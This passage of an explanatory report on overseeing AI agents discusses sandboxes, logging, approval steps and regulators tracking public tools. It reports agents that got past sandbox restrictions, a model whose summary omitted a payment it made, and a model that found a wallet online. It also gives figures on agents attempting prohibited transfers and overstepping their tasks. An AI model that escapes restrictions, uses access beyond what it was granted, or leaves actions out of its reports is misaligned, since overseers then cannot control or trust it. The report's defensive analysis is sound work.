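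Sandboxes can prevent harm even when the model tries to cause it, but only if the isolation works. The 2026 incidents involved both agents that got past their restrictions and environments that people had misconfigured. Developers should therefore test the isolation before each run and monitor it during the run. OpenAI reports that it has now blocked live internet access during training and evaluation.

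Logs are necessary because a model's own summary can omit what it did, as it omitted the payment in the wallet incident. But logs don't stop anything by themselves, and in that incident nearly three months passed before anyone acted on them. Logs should include blocked attempts. In one group of Yu and colleagues' tests, Llama attempted prohibited transfers 82% of the time and the environment blocked them all, so a record of completed transfers would have shown no problem. Few companies seem to have adequate records or controls. In the Salt Labs survey, 12.5% of respondents could consistently trace everything their agents did, and 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved.

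Approval is most useful for irreversible steps. Zhang and colleagues found that agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of other runs. The difference remained after adjusting for the model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, but easier tasks or clearer instructions could still explain part of it. Developers can avoid asking users too often by making more actions reversible, such as by moving mail to a recoverable folder or holding a payment for a day.

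### Monitoring which tools spread

Those measures apply to one company's agents. Stein proposes that governments also monitor public tools to see where risks are growing, and tried this with UK financial authorities. For example, a regulator could use the rapid growth in payment servers to decide whom to interview and what data to request. Later monitoring could measure agents' share of all transactions and whether many agents trade in the same way at once.

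Tracking public tools can provide early warning of new agent capabilities. An unofficial tool for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added one to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. But this tracking shows only which tools are available and roughly how popular they are, not whether anyone has used them to cause harm.

The main objection is that a single general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a shell, can make the whole list uninformative. Stein found that the share of downloads going to such tools rose from 41% to 50% and acknowledges that this makes tool-based oversight harder. Agents also help write many new tools, and an agent that writes a tool for a single task may never publish it.

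This objection rules out using a list of tools to work out what one agent can do. It is a weaker objection to monitoring payment tools as an early sign of a trend, because many developers will still publish convenient payment tools. Stein also suggests monitoring published skills, because a skill can show what people use a browser or shell for.

Limiting an agent's accounts and data is more dependable than limiting which named tools it can use. A shell, for example, can't empty a bank account without some way to log in. But even a complete list of the passwords an agent received may not cover everything it can access. OpenAI's testers never gave the model a wallet, and it found one on the internet. Blocking live internet access prevents this during training and testing, but a company that sells a browser agent can't block it because customers need the agent to use the internet.
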